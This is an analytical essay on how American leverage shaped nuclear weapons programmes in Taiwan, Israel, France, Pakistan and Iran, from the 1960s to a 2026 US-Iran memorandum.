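On 15 December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment*, a US military history, the United States was to establish diplomatic relations with Beijing by 1 January 1979, withdraw all its forces from Taiwan by 30 April, and end the defence treaty by 1 January 1980.

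If Taiwan had complied with American demands only to keep the defence treaty, it now had no reason to continue. Some officials drew that conclusion. At a defence symposium around the new year, one called for nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", though others there objected. Yet when American inspectors returned in May 1979, they found INER's staff "highly cooperative". The two sides were also negotiating a new nuclear agreement, which was to include a confidential assurance that Taiwan still considered itself bound by the NPT and by its secret promises of 1976 to 1978.

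### Why the programme came back

The first settlement left Taiwan with the reactor, the spent fuel and most of the staff. Negroponte (1986), in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, reported that the two governments had agreed in June 1982 to move all the spent fuel, but that the reactor had kept running "unabated" in the meantime. It discharged 180 rods a year, and about 2,000 rods were in storage, roughly eleven years' output. The conversion to safer fuel was also slow. According to a State Department chronology, INER rejected the American design and proposed converting only part of the reactor.

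The 1977 agreement was also ambiguous about research. Vance's officials had to explain in 1978 that it banned work leading towards an enrichment capability as well as enrichment itself. They conceded that some laser research fell in a "grey area" and accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded the agreement. The ambiguity suited Taiwan's government, which wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly but did not yet plan to build one.

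Some people in Taiwan also still wanted a bomb. In 1977 the American embassy warned against complacency because Taiwan's "underlying security fears" would keep giving them an argument for nuclear weapons. The loss of the treaty can only have strengthened that argument. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, reports that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons in three to six months, about as long as the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack.

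Taiwan's case partly supports Lanoszka's view that abandonment makes client states want nuclear weapons. But Taiwan began its programme in the 1960s, while its defence treaty with the United States was in force, so abandonment explains the renewed urgency better than the original decision to start the programme.

Taiwan's engineers did much of the weapons work with computer simulations and high explosives. They designed a small bomb for an attack aircraft to carry in a modified fuel tank. They also began building a secret plutonium separation plant, which was probably the most important missing piece. Accounts differ on how far they got with plutonium. Burr writes that Taiwan had not yet separated any at the facility that American officials discovered in 1988. Taipei Times (2004) reported that unnamed diplomats claimed IAEA samples pointed to separation experiments until about 1984, while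 Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council said that it had abandoned its plutonium experiments in the late 1970s and that they had nothing to do with weapons. The BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* puts Taiwan one or two years from a bomb when the programme ended.

### What Chang Hsien-yi supplied

Inspectors with unlimited access to Taiwan's nuclear facilities could still miss a plant they had not been told about. In March 1986, about a year after Hau's order, Negroponte described the safeguards as "adequate" and the reactor's research programme as "acceptable". Albright told Cheung that Taiwan's cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that American officials did not know how to get past them.

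Chang had trained in nuclear engineering in Tennessee, returned to Taiwan in 1977 and led work at INER on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. He says he feared a war with China, whose leader Deng Xiaoping had threatened to use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. According to Cheung, Chang agreed to talk to the CIA in 1980 and became a regular informant in 1984, but in the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, Chang dated the first contact to 1982. Every few months he met a case officer in Taipei, answered questions about current projects and handed over photographs of sensitive documents.

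Proof mattered because a threat to punish cheating is weaker when the cheating is harder to prove. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that Washington would punish 90 percent of the violations it could prove, but could prove only 20 percent. A government planning to cheat would then face an 18 percent chance of punishment, however much it depended on the United States. If Washington could prove 80 percent, the chance would rise to 72 percent. Proof also made it harder for Taiwan's leaders to reply as Chiang had in 1978, when he said that the United States "should take the President's word". Albright says Chang gave Washington evidence that Taiwan "couldn't deny".

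Albright and Stricker found that Chang was not spying for the United States in the 1970s, although many people had assumed he was, so someone else probably supplied information then. Using Chang's evidence meant losing him as a source because, Farley writes, it was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him. The CIA took him and his family to the United States in January 1988.

### The second round, 1988

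President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. The Reagan administration had feared that General Hau would seize power after Chiang's death and order the development of weapons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Washington pressed Chiang's civilian successor, Lee Teng-hui, to dismantle the separation facility, close the research reactor for good and sign a new promise to give up nuclear weapons research.

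Taiwan complied quickly. Document titles in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) indicate that on 7 January American and Taiwanese officials were still working on a draft agreement about moving spent fuel. By 21 March they were dealing with the reactor's decommissioning, by May with shipping its heavy water to the United States, and by October with visits to the Chungshan institute. American specialists oversaw the dismantling, and about fifty trucks filled the secret plant with concrete. Farley writes that the United States had no significant concerns left by the end of the year.

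### Which dependence gave Washington its leverage?

By 1988 Taiwan had already lost the treaty, so Washington could not use it as a threat. It could still withdraw several other things.

Reactor fuel is the best-documented source of US leverage, because Vance had threatened in writing ten years earlier to end nuclear exports. The threat was larger by 1988, since Taiwan was running six American-designed power reactors and could not enrich uranium. Taiwan could not easily turn to other suppliers, because its lack of diplomatic recognition gave Washington some control over them too. When West German firms wanted to sell to Taiwan in 1980, American officials insisted that Washington would have to approve and that Taiwan's promises to the United States would cover the German equipment.

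Arms were probably just as important. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 committed the United States to helping Taiwan maintain its defence, and according to the Global Taiwan Institute, Reagan wrote in 1982, "We keep our promises to Taiwan—period". These commitments were weaker than a treaty, but few other countries would risk Beijing's anger by selling Taiwan weapons or defending it. The end of the guarantee may therefore have made Taiwan more dependent on the American support that remained. Trade added to this dependence. American goods made up over 22 percent of the island's imports at the end of the 1980s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *For America, Taipei Offers an Example of Chinese Democracy*, and Taiwan sold the United States far more than it bought.

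Albright and Stricker think Taiwan had to choose between relying on the United States and acting alone, which would have meant losing reactor fuel, essential imports and perhaps its safety. This seems right, but it is their interpretation of the whole relationship, and the exact threats Washington made in 1988 are not on record. Lee's position probably helped too, since he had just taken office, needed American support, and had little reason to protect a programme that strengthened a powerful general. Taiwan could offer Washington little in return, because its chip manufacturer TSMC was only a year old.

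Taiwan's case shows that US pressure can work without a formal security guarantee, though it cannot show that economic dependence would have been enough without military dependence. Taiwan gave up the programme while China still threatened it and while it did not fully trust the United States, which suggests that a patron does not have to settle its client's security fears first.

### Who could have learned from it?

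Miller thinks that American action against Taiwan made later threats more believable elsewhere, while Lanoszka thinks it was probably too quiet for that.

Much of the detail supports Lanoszka's argument. The 1977 agreement was secret, the reactor shutdown had a cover story, and Vance made his threat in a private letter. Farley notes that Washington did not raise the programme in multilateral forums and tried to spare Taiwan public embarrassment.

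But some of the pressure was visible. The *Washington Post* reported the suspected reprocessing in August 1976, Taiwan publicly renounced it the next month, and State Department officials testified about it openly in the Senate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), the *New York Times* revealed in March 1988 that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant under American pressure. An attentive government could have learned that Washington objected and that Taiwan gave way, but it could not easily have learned what Washington had threatened, which it would need to know to judge its own risk. Suppliers such as Canada and West Germany saw more, because Washington needed their cooperation.

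Taiwan's return to weapons work is harder for Miller's theory to explain, because no other government knew as much about the US threats of 1976 to 1978. The theory can explain it if Taiwan's leaders expected to keep the work secret, as they reasonably could for several years. In that case, credible sanctions could deter a dependent state only while it also believed Washington would find out.

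## Israel, Dimona and the 1969 Nixon–Meir understanding

Israel hid a plutonium plant from American visitors in the 1960s, as Taiwan tried to do in the 1980s. But Washington had no informant in Israel, like Chang Hsien-yi in Taiwan, who could prove it in time. Israel probably already had a bomb when American officials became convinced it was close to one, and President Nixon chose to accept an arsenal that Israel kept secret. Israel needed American arms more than ever before at the time, so the case is evidence against the view that dependence by itself gives Washington leverage.

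### A French reactor in the Negev

In 1955 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion ordered a secret study of whether Israel could build the facilities for making nuclear explosives, and he put Shimon Peres, the director general of the defence ministry, in charge of it. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes how Peres looked for a foreign supplier that could provide as much of the programme as possible.

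Israel first asked the United States about a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor, but dropped the idea after American officials replied that a reactor able to make plutonium would need stricter inspection. In 1956, while France and Israel were planning the Suez attack on Egypt together, France agreed to sell Israel a small research reactor. A year later it agreed to supply a much larger one at Dimona, in the Negev desert. Norway sold the heavy water. Israel also bought a small American research reactor for another site, partly as camouflage for Dimona.

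The French deal included a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, very few people on either side knew about it.

US diplomats first heard of the Dimona reactor from an American businessman in the summer of 1960. When the US ambassador flew near the site that September, his Israeli host told him it was a textile plant. In December the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, admitted that France had helped build the reactor. Asked who was paying, he said he assumed the money came from the United States. The Eisenhower administration, with only weeks left in office, considered withholding economic aid but apparently did not.

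The Eisenhower administration had better intelligence on Dimona than its successors. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a December 1960 report that stated outright that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant. Every later American estimate Burr and Cohen know of treated this as an open question until the late 1960s, and nobody has explained why.

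### Kennedy's letters

President Kennedy sent scientists to Dimona in 1961 and again in 1962, when the visit lasted 45 minutes. In January 1963 American intelligence estimated that the reactor, at full power, could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. That April Kennedy asked Ben-Gurion to accept American visits every six months.

The State Department's scientists explained that a reactor used only for research would need its fuel changed about every two years, but one run to make plutonium for weapons would discharge fuel about every six months. An annual visit could therefore miss a whole load of fuel.

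Ben-Gurion avoided answering. He wrote to Kennedy about the danger of another Holocaust and asked for a security guarantee, which Kennedy refused because it would damage American relations with the Arab states. Robert Komer, a White House adviser, thought Israel would go ahead with a nuclear programme unless it got a guarantee. The State Department proposed offering assurances in return for a freeze on nuclear weapons and missiles in Israel and Egypt, but Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, resisted inspection and the plan failed. Kennedy therefore never tried the combination of threat and promise that Gerzhoy recommends. It might not have worked, since Ben-Gurion had said no guarantee or alliance could protect Israel unless it was strong enough on its own.

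In May, according to the letters published by the National Security Archive, Kennedy also warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get "reliable information" about the country's nuclear work. A firmer letter, with detailed conditions for the visits, reached Tel Aviv on 16 June, the day Ben-Gurion resigned. Israeli politicians have disagreed ever since about whether the pressure over Dimona contributed to his resignation.

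The American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, gave almost the same letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, on 5 July. Eshkol said he was surprised and that Israel would do what it had to for its security. He replied more than six weeks later, agreeing in principle to regular visits but not committing to two a year. Kennedy's advisers suggested answering as if he had agreed to two, and Kennedy's reply did not mention the difference.

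Israel made this partial concession even though the United States had not built Dimona and Israel had broken no agreement or international law, as the Archive points out in *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange*. Israel's general need for American goodwill was enough to make it let Americans into the site. But Kennedy had threatened Israel over information, not over the bomb itself, so Israel could satisfy him by letting Americans in and making sure they found nothing.

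### What the visitors saw

American teams visited Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969. The first visit, in January 1964, lasted about 11 hours. The Israelis said they had postponed a small reprocessing plant and showed the team the empty space. The team concluded that Israel would need two or three years to produce a device once it decided to.

Before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for at least two days on site, full access to operating records, and the right to take independent measurements. Eshkol refused, saying the Americans must come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", and Washington did not object, according to Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*. The team got ten hours, and the Israelis ended the visit before the team could see inside every building. They also treated questions about uranium bought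 abroad as outside the visit's scope.

The three members of the 1966 team were more confident, writing in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) that they had been given "complete access". They accounted for about 41 tonnes of uranium by checking records and counting some of the fuel. The records showed that the reactor had run at 7.8 percent of its capacity over the past year. American agencies had estimated in 1964 that Dimona could make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium in two years if Israel ran it for that purpose. At 7.8 percent of capacity, it would have made less than half a kilogram a year. The team also inspected the room once set aside for reprocessing and found air filters stored there.

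The team listed some reservations. It could not trace 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina, and it could not rule out a second reactor or a chemical plant elsewhere. It urged American intelligence to watch the whole country.

According to Al Majalla, Israel had finished the plant at Dimona by 1965 and was making weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing the site before each visit. They reprocessed the reactor's fuel every six months, the interval that had worried the State Department in 1963. If that is right, the operating records shown to the 1966 team were almost certainly false.

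Early in 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had finished a reprocessing plant at Dimona, or soon would, and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence bureau found some of this plausible and wanted the next team to visit Dimona to look into it. The team went in April and reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, as war approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices. It had a plan to set one off as a demonstration if its survival was at stake.

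Visits every six months, with independent measurements, would have made the fuel harder to hide, but they might still have missed the underground plant. The visits that did take place gave Israel time and let Washington assure Nasser that Dimona was peaceful.

### The Phantom sale

Israel's need for American weapons grew quickly in these years. Kennedy had agreed to supply Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, but Israel still got most of its combat aircraft from France. In February 1965 President Johnson approved the direct sale of Patton tanks. The State Department wanted Israel to accept international supervision of its nuclear programme in return. According to the historian Jeremy Salt, Johnson seemed to agree at first but then settled for a renewed statement that Israel did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. In June 1967 France imposed an arms embargo, leaving the United States as the only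 realistic source of advanced aircraft.

Israel wanted to buy the F-4 Phantom, a fighter-bomber. In the autumn of 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, negotiated the sale with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, and tried to make it conditional on Israel signing the NPT. Burr and Cohen (2014) report in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* that President Johnson told Warnke to back off.

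The two negotiators also disagreed about what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, which Israel had promised since 1965 not to be the first to do. Warnke thought a country introduced them when it possessed all the physical parts of one. Rabin said that, in his personal view, it did so only when it tested a weapon or publicly acknowledged having it. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build any number of untested, unacknowledged bombs and still keep its promise. In the letters that completed the sale, each government reserved its own interpretation.

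### The review of 1969

Warnke stayed on for a few weeks under Nixon and urged the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to try again. Laird pressed for action, and in April 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a secret review of the Israeli programme.

The State and Defense departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise not to make nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about tactics. State preferred to start with persuasion and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to press hard from the start. One Pentagon official, Ralph Earle, proposed offering steady military aid in exchange, which would have added an incentive to the pressure.

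By July senior officials planned to have Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, and David Packard, Laird's deputy, question Rabin about Israel's intentions. If he stonewalled, they would tell him at a second meeting that this put future arms supplies in doubt. Israel had bought the Phantoms but not yet received them. Packard wrote to Laird that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

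Nixon approved the questions but not using the Phantoms as leverage. Kissinger told Richardson on 16 July that the president was "leery" of doing so. Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July and asked what Israel meant by "introduce", whether it would sign the NPT, and what it planned to do with its missiles. Rabin gave no answers and later proposed leaving the matter to Prime Minister Golda Meir, who was due in Washington in September. The American team that visited Dimona in July found that Israeli restrictions prevented a full examination. Barbour asked Meir for another visit but did not get one.

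In a July 1969 memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger was already considering a smaller aim. He wrote that the United States could not control Israel's nuclear programme and might not want to try, and that the one thing it might achieve was "to persuade them to keep what they have secret". He thought secrecy would serve American interests because an Israeli bomb would have few international effects until it became public. He particularly feared that the Soviet Union might respond to a test or announcement by giving the Arab states a nuclear guarantee, as The Washington Times (2009) reported.

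The memorandum also contains the case against this aim. The United States would be complicit in Israel's arsenal while claiming to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and Israel could still make its weapons known without technically breaking a promise.

### The meeting of 26 September 1969

Nixon and Meir met alone, and historians have found no record in either country's archives of what they agreed. Barbour and Joseph Sisco, the State Department's head of Middle East policy, asked for Nixon's notes, which he had promised them. Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on a memorandum about their request.

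The papers from before and after the meeting are more useful. They are described in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006):

- Just before the meeting, the State Department advised Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb".
- On 7 October Rabin answered Richardson's questions. Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the NPT after its election, and would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972.
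- In November Kissinger told Nixon that Israel's assurances gave the administration a "rationale for standing down".
- On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT".
- The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, who were still trying to arrange one in June.

Historians infer from this sequence that Meir promised not to test a nuclear weapon or declare that Israel had one, and that Nixon stopped pressing her to give up the programme or sign the treaty. Nixon's part is well supported, because the pressure did stop and Rabin cited the meeting as the reason for Israel's position. Meir's exact promise is less certain. It may have been vaguer than historians' version, with both sides working out its meaning afterwards.

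The understanding outlasted both leaders' time in office. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's programme, and officials chose not to disclose the CIA's belief that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. As long as Israel did not test, it also avoided the Glenn Amendment's penalty for nuclear explosions.

### Dependence rose while pressure fell

The main episodes of the decade show the two moving in opposite directions.

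| Year | What Israel got or wanted from Washington | American pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Economic aid and a small research reactor | Officials considered withholding aid | Israel said Dimona was peaceful and allowed a visit in 1961 |
| 1963 | Hawk missiles, political support and a guarantee, which Kennedy refused | Kennedy warned that American support was at risk | Eshkol accepted visits, but not two a year |
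| 1965 | Patton tanks | Officials wanted international supervision, but Johnson dropped it | Israel repeated its promises |
| 1968 | Phantom aircraft | Warnke asked for an NPT signature, but Johnson dropped it | Israel kept its own definition of "introduce" |
| 1969 | Delivery of the Phantoms, sooner if possible | Officials wanted to threaten arms supplies, but Nixon refused | Israel probably promised not to test or declare a weapon |
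| 1970 | More arms and aid | None | Israel declined to sign the NPT, and the visits ended |

Washington made its most explicit threat in 1963, when it had the least to withhold. By 1969 it could have delayed aircraft that Israel could not replace, but Nixon decided not to. In the yielding condition, L had grown a great deal, but p, the chance that Israel would lose American support by defying Washington, had fallen almost to zero.

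### Why Washington did not use its leverage

Israel's limited dependence on the United States explains much of what happened in 1963. The nuclear programme itself needed nothing that the United States supplied. The reactor was French, the heavy water was Norwegian, and the uranium came from France, Argentina and Israel's own phosphates. Washington persuaded France not to deliver a reprocessing plant to South Korea, but it did not discover the Dimona project until France had been working on it for years. Cohen and Burr think that American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project if Washington had found out a year or two earlier. By 1969 Israel's dependence was no longer limited, so this explanation does not apply to that year's events.

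Domestic politics is a better explanation for the later years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* concludes from declassified papers that cancelling the jets would have been politically disastrous at home. Warnke's talks with Rabin spanned the presidential election of November 1968, a bad time for Johnson to hold up the sale. However, Kennedy faced similar pressure in 1963, when he was thinking about re-election and a White House aide who handled the domestic politics of Israel was clearing the State Department's telegrams on the subject. Kennedy threatened Israel anyway, though only in private and without saying what he would withhold. Politics seems to have limited the kinds of threats presidents would make more than it stopped them from making any.

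Cold War aims gave the United States reasons both to stop an Israeli bomb and to avoid weakening Israel. In 1963 Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, warned that an Israeli bomb would drive the Arab states towards Moscow. By 1969 the Arab states were already close to Moscow, and Israel was a useful partner against Soviet clients. An unacknowledged Israeli arsenal let Nixon keep that partner and avoid some of the Arab reaction that Kent had feared.

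The last explanation is that the programme had gone too far to reverse. Israel had assembled devices in 1967, and the visits had shown how well it could hide things. Even signing the NPT might have changed little, since Kissinger thought Israel could use the treaty's loopholes to continue its weapons research. This is a good reason for giving up on ending the programme completely, but a weaker one for not using the Phantoms as leverage at all, because Laird, Packard and Richardson knew roughly how advanced the programme was and still wanted to try. Washington also stopped Taiwan's programme in 1988, when Taiwan was only a year or two from a bomb.

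Nixon left no record of his reasons, so any ranking of these explanations is partly guesswork. Most plausibly, Israel's nuclear progress lowered what US officials thought they could achieve, and political and strategic concerns made Nixon unwilling to press Israel for even that much.

### Settling for a hidden arsenal

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, compare US policy toward Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, three friendly states that built nuclear weapons. They find that the United States first tried to prevent each state from getting a bomb. When that failed, it bargained for lesser restraints: no tests, no public declaration, no finished weapons, or no transfer of nuclear material to other states. They therefore dispute that Washington simply made an exception for Israel.

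This correction is useful because the harm from a state getting the bomb depends partly on what it does afterwards. A public Israeli arsenal would have put Egypt under more pressure to seek its own or to ask Moscow for protection. Hal Brands, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), thinks American policy may have helped to prevent that. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald suspects that Washington would have tied the Phantom sale to the NPT if Israel had mattered less to it. She argues that Rabinowitz and Miller show the United States tried harder than people had assumed, but not that it treated valuable allies as strictly as others. A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* described the same deals more bluntly, as turning a "blind eye" to the programmes as long as nobody tested.

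The 1969 understanding shows US leverage only to the extent that it changed what Israel would have done anyway, and Israel had favoured ambiguity long before Nixon asked for it. Peres told Kennedy in April 1963 that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons into the region. A month later Ben-Gurion told Barbour that it suited Israel if the Arab governments were "worried rather than reassured" about Dimona. Israel did give something up by making the promise, since a test would have shown that its bombs worked, and it had been ready to set one off in 1967. Israel has still not acknowledged an arsenal or carried out a confirmed test, although some analysts attribute the suspected explosion of 1979 to Israel, alone or with South Africa.

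## France, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea: pressure with weaker results

Israel had a lot to lose in 1969, but Nixon chose not to threaten it. American leverage failed elsewhere for other reasons. Washington barely pressed France before the French had a bomb, and it needed Pakistan's help too much to keep punishing it. The United States had cut most of its ties with Iran and North Korea long before it wanted to use them as leverage. Yet Libya, which was also isolated from the United States, gave up its programme in 2003.

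### France: little to withhold, and little effort

France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. It had belonged to NATO for almost eleven years, and it hosted American troops and air bases. But its weapons programme relied on the United States for almost nothing. The reactors at Marcoule ran on unenriched uranium from French mines, and French engineers built the plant that separated the plutonium.

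France needed American money in January 1958, when it was running out of foreign currency. The United States, the International Monetary Fund and a European payments body lent it about $650 million, with conditions on the French budget. Three months later Félix Gaillard, the prime minister who had obtained the loan, ordered preparations for a nuclear test in early 1960.

Washington might have used the loan to press France over the bomb, but President Eisenhower doubted that anyone could stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Coe quotes him as saying that Americans who expected to keep their nuclear secrets were "sticking our heads in the sand". Officials also disagreed about how much harm a French bomb would do. According to a 1957 intelligence estimate, it would not necessarily set off other programmes in Western Europe, but according to a CIA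 memorandum that May, West Germany was almost certain to follow.

Kennedy tried harder to restrain France's nuclear program, but by then France had tested a bomb. In 1963 he offered nuclear help if France signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests, and de Gaulle refused. A threat to stop protecting France would not have been believable, because the United States was defending West Germany, which a Soviet army would have had to cross to reach France. When de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave, France lost little of its protection.

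The French case shows that a well-protected client can still have little to lose if its patron cannot protect the client's neighbours without protecting it as well. The case can't show that a serious threat would have failed in 1958, because nobody made one.

### Pakistan: aid lost, regained and lost again

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started a nuclear weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after India defeated Pakistan and helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. Pakistan ordered a reprocessing plant from France to extract plutonium, and it built centrifuges to enrich uranium, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

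In 1976 US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, 110 attack aircraft if he gave up the reprocessing plant Pakistan was buying from France. Bhutto refused. France stopped work on the plant in 1978 under American pressure, and it had similarly failed to deliver a plant to South Korea. The United States could not stop Pakistan's centrifuge program in the same way, because A. Q. Khan bought the parts from many small European firms.

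American aid followed events in Afghanistan more closely than it followed Pakistan's nuclear work.

| Date | What Washington did | Aid at stake |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | Stopped new aid over the French plant, then resumed it in 1978 | Development aid |
| April 1979 | Cut aid under the Symington Amendment, because of the centrifuge plant at Kahuta | About $40 million a year |
| January 1980 | Offered new aid, a few weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | $400 million over two years, which General Zia ul-Haq dismissed as "peanuts" |
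| 1981 | Congress allowed a six-year waiver of the Symington Amendment | $3.2 billion over six years, and the sale of 40 F-16 fighters |
| 1985 | Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device | No immediate change |
| 1987 | Renewed the waiver | About $4 billion over six years |
| October 1990 | President George H. W. Bush did not certify, and aid stopped | More than $500 million a year, and 28 F-16s for which Pakistan had paid $658 million |

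The 1981 aid package came to about $530 million a year, thirteen times what Pakistan had lost two years earlier. Pakistan had made no nuclear concession to explain the increase. The United States was arming the Afghan guerrillas who fought the Soviet army, and the weapons had to go through Pakistan. This very strong reverse dependence let Pakistan defy Washington for most of the decade with almost no risk of losing US support. After an American court convicted a man in 1987 of trying to export special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges, Reagan waived the aid cutoff that the law prescribed.

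Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and the aid ended twenty months later. By then Pakistan could assemble a bomb, so complying would have meant dismantling a capability it had spent eighteen years building. The cut-off may have had some effect, since Pakistani officials said they froze production of highly enriched uranium in 1991. But it also left Washington with less to withdraw. When India tested in May 1998, President Bill Clinton offered Pakistan aircraft and aid if it did not respond in kind, but Pakistan tested within three weeks.

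The new sanctions that followed mostly ended after the attacks of September 2001, when Washington again needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan. For the second time, Pakistan's usefulness had outweighed American objections to its bomb. Its other patron, China, sold it arms and, by Khan's account, gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s.

Pakistan's case is consistent with Miller's theory, since the threat of sanctions was hardly credible for most of the 1980s. But the sanctions laws were evidently less automatic than they looked, because Congress itself wrote the 1981 waiver.

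### Iran under the Shah and after him

Iran had close ties with the United States until 1979 and almost none afterwards, so the same country can be compared under both conditions. Under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, it bought huge quantities of American arms, and in 1974 it announced plans for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power. The United States was willing to sell reactors but wanted a say over what happened to the spent fuel. The Shah objected to terms stricter than other buyers got. After four years of argument, negotiators initialled an agreement in 1978. It allowed Iran to reprocess American fuel only with American consent, and it included an American promise that no other buyer would get better treatment.

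The Iranian revolution came before the United States and Iran had signed the draft nuclear agreement. The draft suggests that an Iran that wanted American technology would accept limits on its use, even though the Shah had a fairly strong bargaining position. German and French companies were also selling him reactors, and Washington relied on his oil and on his army in the Gulf. The limits do not prove that he had given up on a weapon, since Lanoszka counts Iran among the American partners that started weapons programmes in those years.

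After Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979, the United States ended arms sales and broke off relations. In 1995 Clinton banned almost all the trade that remained. When an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, the United States had almost no trade of its own with Iran that it could threaten to cut off.

The United States instead put pressure on Iran through the countries that bought its oil. Between 2010 and 2012 Congress passed laws that threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil. Such penalties, aimed at third countries, are called secondary sanctions. Iran did not depend much on the United States, but it did depend on its customers, who needed access to dollars far more than they needed Iranian oil. The European Union went further and banned imports of Iranian oil in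 July 2012. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It would run only about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years. It also accepted wider inspection. American officials calculated that its breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year. In January 2016 Iran got relief from most of the nuclear sanctions.

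The sanctions probably did a lot to bring Iran to this agreement, but so did the US decision to drop its longstanding demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them in stages, reaching 60 percent enrichment in 2021. This time the other parties to the deal opposed the sanctions, and one of them, China, became a substitute buyer for Iran's oil. Anderson and colleagues report that Iran kept selling oil to China throughout Trump's first term, and that by 2022 it was selling China more than in 2017, before the sanctions returned. China also promised $400 billion of investment over 25 years in return for discounted oil, though the oil sales are better evidence of its support.

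Donald Trump wanted a much better agreement with Iran than the 2015 nuclear deal. Colin Kahl, who had worked on that deal, thought Washington could not get one with less leverage than it had in 2015. Joe Biden later failed to restore even the original deal.

### Iran since June 2025

By the end of May 2025, Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Vice President JD Vance admitted afterwards that the US government did not know whether the stockpile had survived. UN sanctions returned that September.

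On 26 February 2026 Iran made a new offer to pause enrichment for several years and then run a limited programme to fuel research reactors, according to officials' accounts in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. Iran would not have stockpiled enriched uranium gas and would have accepted broad inspection. The association thinks the American side misunderstood Iran's position, which probably helped persuade Trump that the talks were going nowhere. Two days after the offer, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They said they wanted to change the regime as well as hit the nuclear programme, as the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) records.

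A ceasefire followed in April, and on 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out the terms. Iran repeated that it would never acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States committed to ending all its sanctions on Iran, and the Treasury immediately allowed Iran to sell oil until 21 August. American officials, however, described the relief as a waiver, not a permanent end to sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026).

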